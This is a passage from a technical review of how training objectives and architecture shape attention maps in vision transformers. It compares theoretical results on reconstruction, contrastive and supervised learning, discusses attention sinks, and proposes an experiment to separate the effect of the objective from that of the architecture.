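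Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) formalize this argument in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They divide the hidden causes of a picture into content, which augmentation leaves unchanged, and style, which it may change. Under certain conditions, training on pairs of views recovers the content up to an invertible mapping. Content includes the background whenever augmentation leaves it unchanged.

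Reconstruction hides one patch and trains the network to predict it from the other two with squared error. The best prediction of a hidden object is $0.8\,b$, which leaves an average error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The object's position should therefore attend to the background, and the background's position to the object. Neither visible patch helps predict hidden noise. But regions in photographs usually cover several patches. If each patch has an identical visible neighbor, every position does best by attending to that neighbor, and the error is zero even for the noise. Because of this redundancy within regions, reconstruction then rewards a different attention map for each query.

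### Strong and weak irrelevant variation

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analyzes linear versions of supervised, joint-embedding and reconstruction training. The data combine signal with noise that is independent of the label, and a parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly augmentation varies that noise. With enough data, supervised training filters out the noise regardless of the augmentation. Joint-embedding and reconstruction training, which don't use labels, can retain it even with unlimited data if $\alpha$ is too small.

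Suppose a network has room for one component, either signal or noise. Augmentation adds variance 1 to the signal's original variance of 1, and $\alpha^2 v$ to the noise's original variance of $v$. The joint-embedding solution keeps the component whose original variance is the larger share of its total. This share is $1/2$ for the signal and $1/(1+\alpha^2)$ for the noise, so the solution keeps the signal if $\alpha^2 > 1$, regardless of $v$. Reconstruction also favors components with large variance. It keeps the signal if $1/\sqrt2 > \sqrt{v/(1+\alpha^2)}$, which is equivalent to $\alpha^2 > 2v-1$. For strong noise with $v=4$, this requires $\alpha^2 > 7$. For weak noise with $v=1/4$, the condition always holds.

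Strong irrelevant variation, such as a busy background, should thus interfere more with reconstruction than with joint embedding. But these linear networks have no attention, and the model does not cover backgrounds correlated with the label. Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on damaged images from ImageNet-100. Between the mildest and the most severe damage, MAE lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average, DINO 10.5% and BYOL 12.4%. The two joint-embedding networks, DINO and BYOL, thus had similar losses, even though DINO used a ViT and BYOL a ResNet.

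### Reconstruction and contrastive learning in a one-layer transformer

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, derive attention maps directly. In their data, each picture belongs to a cluster, and each cluster divides the $P$ patches into areas. All patches in an area share a feature, whose strength can vary between pictures. One area is "global", with about $P^{\kappa_c}$ patches, where $\kappa_c$ is at least slightly above 0.5. The others are "local", with about $P^{\kappa_s}$ patches, where $\kappa_s$ is at most 0.5. With $P = 10{,}000$, $\kappa_c = 0.75$ and $\kappa_s = 0.25$, the global area has 1,000 patches and each local area has 10.

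The network has one single-head attention layer. It merges the query and key matrices into a single learned matrix and uses the patches themselves as values. The matrix starts at zero, so every patch initially attends equally to all patches. In the example, the global area gets 10% of the attention and each local area 0.1%.

For masked reconstruction, Huang and colleagues prove that each hidden patch ends up attending almost entirely to visible patches of its own area, however small that area is. A patch in a local area may first have to unlearn its attention to the global one. Ignoring constants, the initial push away from the global area is $P^{-2(1-\kappa_c)} = 0.01$, and the push toward the patch's own area is $P^{-(1-\kappa_s)} = 0.001$. The patch therefore turns away from the global area first and toward its own area second. The difference between the exponents is the paper's "information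 gap",

$$\Delta = (1-\kappa_s) - 2(1-\kappa_c),$$

which is 0.25 here. When $\Delta$ is clearly negative, the first phase disappears.

In the contrastive version, the network averages its outputs over all patches. Leaving out the feature strengths, two views of one picture have the similarity

$$\frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{p,p'}\sum_i A_{p\to i}\,A'_{p'\to i},$$

where $A_{p \to i}$ is the attention of patch $p$ to the visible part of area $i$ in one view, and $A'$ is the same for the other view. If all patches divide their attention equally between two areas, the similarity is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. If all attend to the same area, it is 1. This rewards a shared choice of one area, and the global area's larger initial attention decides which. Huang and colleagues prove that every patch ends up attending to the global area, which would explain the shared late-layer maps that Park and colleagues found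 in MoCo-v3.

In the three-patch example, by contrast, spreading attention over everything the views share lowered the loss. Huang and colleagues use a different data model, in which the cluster determines the feature of every area, so a network that has recognized the global feature learns little more about the picture from the local ones. Real pictures often contain local details that vary independently and could help a network tell the pictures apart.

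The "global" area is also defined only as the one that covers the most patches. Huang and colleagues intend it to represent the main object, but in a photograph of a small bird over the sea, the largest uniform area is water. The theorem does not explain why MoCo-v3 and DINO attend to objects in such pictures.

The two proofs differ in more than the loss. In the contrastive network, a query depends only on the patch's position, not its content. The contrastive data also contain added noise, and the loss penalizes large attention weights in the learned matrix.

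To test the prediction on real networks, Huang and colleagues examined the last layer of four ViT-B/16 networks. They listed the positions of the ten patches that each query attends to most and measured how much these lists differ between queries. MAE's attention maps were more diverse than those of MoCo-v3, DINO and the supervised DeiT. Walmer and colleagues found the same split for attention range.

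### Labels in a one-layer transformer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied supervised training in *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers*. Each token in their data is a noisy copy of one of several patterns. Two of these patterns determine the label by majority vote, and the rest have no effect on it. For example, a picture with more "bird" tokens than "plane" tokens is labeled "bird". The network has one attention layer followed by a two-layer perceptron, and averages the results over all tokens.

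They prove that every token's attention concentrates on the patterns that match the label, with a total weight approaching one. Training lengthens the queries and keys of the two label patterns while leaving those of the other patterns almost unchanged. As the inner products of these lengthened queries and keys grow, softmax shifts weight toward the label patterns. The proof assumes an initial network that already maps different patterns to nearly perpendicular directions, which resembles starting from a pretrained network.

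Attention also reduces the data required. If a fraction $\alpha_*$ of the tokens is relevant, the bounds on the number of training pictures grow roughly as $1/\alpha_*^2$ with trained attention and $1/\alpha_*^4$ without it. Ignoring constants, training on pictures with 10% relevant tokens would require 100 times fewer examples with attention. In a synthetic test with 50 tokens per picture, half of them relevant, the attention on relevant tokens rose close to one.

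Some maps of real networks fit the prediction. *Rethinking Supervised Pre-training for Better Downstream Transferring* (2021) compared example maps from a supervised contrastive network and MoCo-v2. The supervised maps concentrated on objects related to the label, while the MoCo-v2 maps spread over the whole picture, including the background. But the late CLS maps of supervised ViTs do not fit, because they show strong attention to a few patches at seemingly arbitrary positions.

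### Which assumption fails in deep supervised networks?

The assumption that the background is irrelevant to the label often fails. Li, Wang and colleagues show this with a five-layer ViT trained to tell birds from airplanes on pictures where 90% of the birds but only 10% of the airplanes had plants in the background. Removing background tokens raised accuracy on test pictures that lacked this correlation. A correlated background could draw attention away from the object but would not explain why the attention falls on a few scattered patches instead of the whole background.

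The assumption that a token represents its own patch is a better candidate. It holds for the input to a one-layer network, but deeper layers receive tokens that already contain information from other patches. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) examined the second-to-last layer of CLIP's vision transformer and found that an ordinary patch was linked mainly to its neighbors, while strongly attended patches, known as attention sinks, were linked to tokens spread widely over the foreground or background, depending on the head. If a background token holds information about the bird, attending to it would be consistent with the theorem's mechanism.

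The one-layer network also lacks a residual connection, so all information about the picture must pass through attention. In a deep network, the residual connection preserves a token even if a head adds nothing. Softmax still forces that head to distribute a total weight of one, and a token with a near-zero value vector is a harmless place to put it. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that if a sink receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output has length at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$, then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

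$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}.$$

With 95% of the attention on the sink, $\delta = 0.01$ and $V = 1$, the sink's value can be at most 0.063 long.

In the largest DINOv2 network, Fesser and colleagues found sinks of this kind mostly in early and middle layers. In deeper layers, they found sinks that have value vectors of ordinary length and add nearly the same vector to every token. Setting these value vectors to zero changed the final patch representations substantially, but replacing them with a sink's value vector from another picture had much less effect. The sinks in the tested heads therefore seem to contribute mostly the same thing for every picture. This weakens the explanation that these patches receive attention because they store information about the object, although probes can recover such information from high-norm tokens.

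Their main experiments are on DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, so it is unclear which kind of sink produces the scattered patches in a supervised ViT. Similar artifacts occur under several objectives, and *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) found them even in maps averaged over many pictures. This suggests that depth and residual connections are the more likely reasons for the mismatch, but the objective still matters, since the original DINO has no high-norm tokens.

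The networks in both theorems average over patches and have no CLS token, while most published maps show CLS attention. The token also changes the attention between patches because it can be an attention sink, as *EDIT* (2025) found in ViT-S. Fesser and colleagues observed that the CLS token is the main sink in early layers and patches are in deeper ones.

The theorems also simplify the augmentation and the images. Huang and colleagues create contrastive views only by hiding random patches, without the color changes and blur that MoCo-v3 uses. In their images, patches from the same area differ only by added noise, and different features are exactly perpendicular. The theorems do not cover self-distillation, DINO's objective, and results for one objective may not extend to its successors. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) reports that DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored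 far below DINO at separating objects by patch similarity, because a small set of feature directions dominated the similarities. Scaling down those directions raised the small DINOv2's score on one video test from 23.7 to 69.6.

### A prediction that separates objective from architecture

One could train ResNet-50 and ViT-S, each with labels and with a contrastive loss, on objects pasted onto backgrounds typical of their class. The two views of an object would share a background in one condition and have backgrounds drawn independently from those typical of the class in the other. A supervised network processes each view separately, so its training images have the same distribution in both conditions, and only the contrastive task changes. In the three-patch example without noise, the contrastive loss for attending to both object and background rises from 0.29 with shared backgrounds to 0.54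 with independent ones, while the loss for attending to the object alone stays at 0.35.

If the objective determines where the networks attend, the influence maps of both contrastive networks should move off the background in the second condition, and those of both supervised networks should stay the same. If the architecture determines where they attend, the maps should differ between ResNet-50 and ViT-S but change little between conditions. A shift in only one of the contrastive networks would mean that objective and architecture interact. Ryali and colleagues' accuracy results are consistent with the first outcome, since background changes helped joint-embedding networks but not the supervised one. However, they did not test transformers.

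The scattered attention of supervised ViTs needs a separate test. Fesser and colleagues trained a ViT-L with LeJEPA, a joint-embedding method, with and without a gate that lets a head suppress its own output. The gate reduced the number of near-zero sinks from 0.25 per image to none but raised the number of sinks that add a shared vector from 0.09 to 3.80. So changing the architecture can change the sinks even when the objective stays fixed. Training DeiT and DINO with and without such a gate, under the same augmentation, would show whether sinks explain the difference in their attention. If they do, removing both kinds of sink should close most of the gap in how much attention falls on the object. If the gap remains, the objective must affect attention in some other way.
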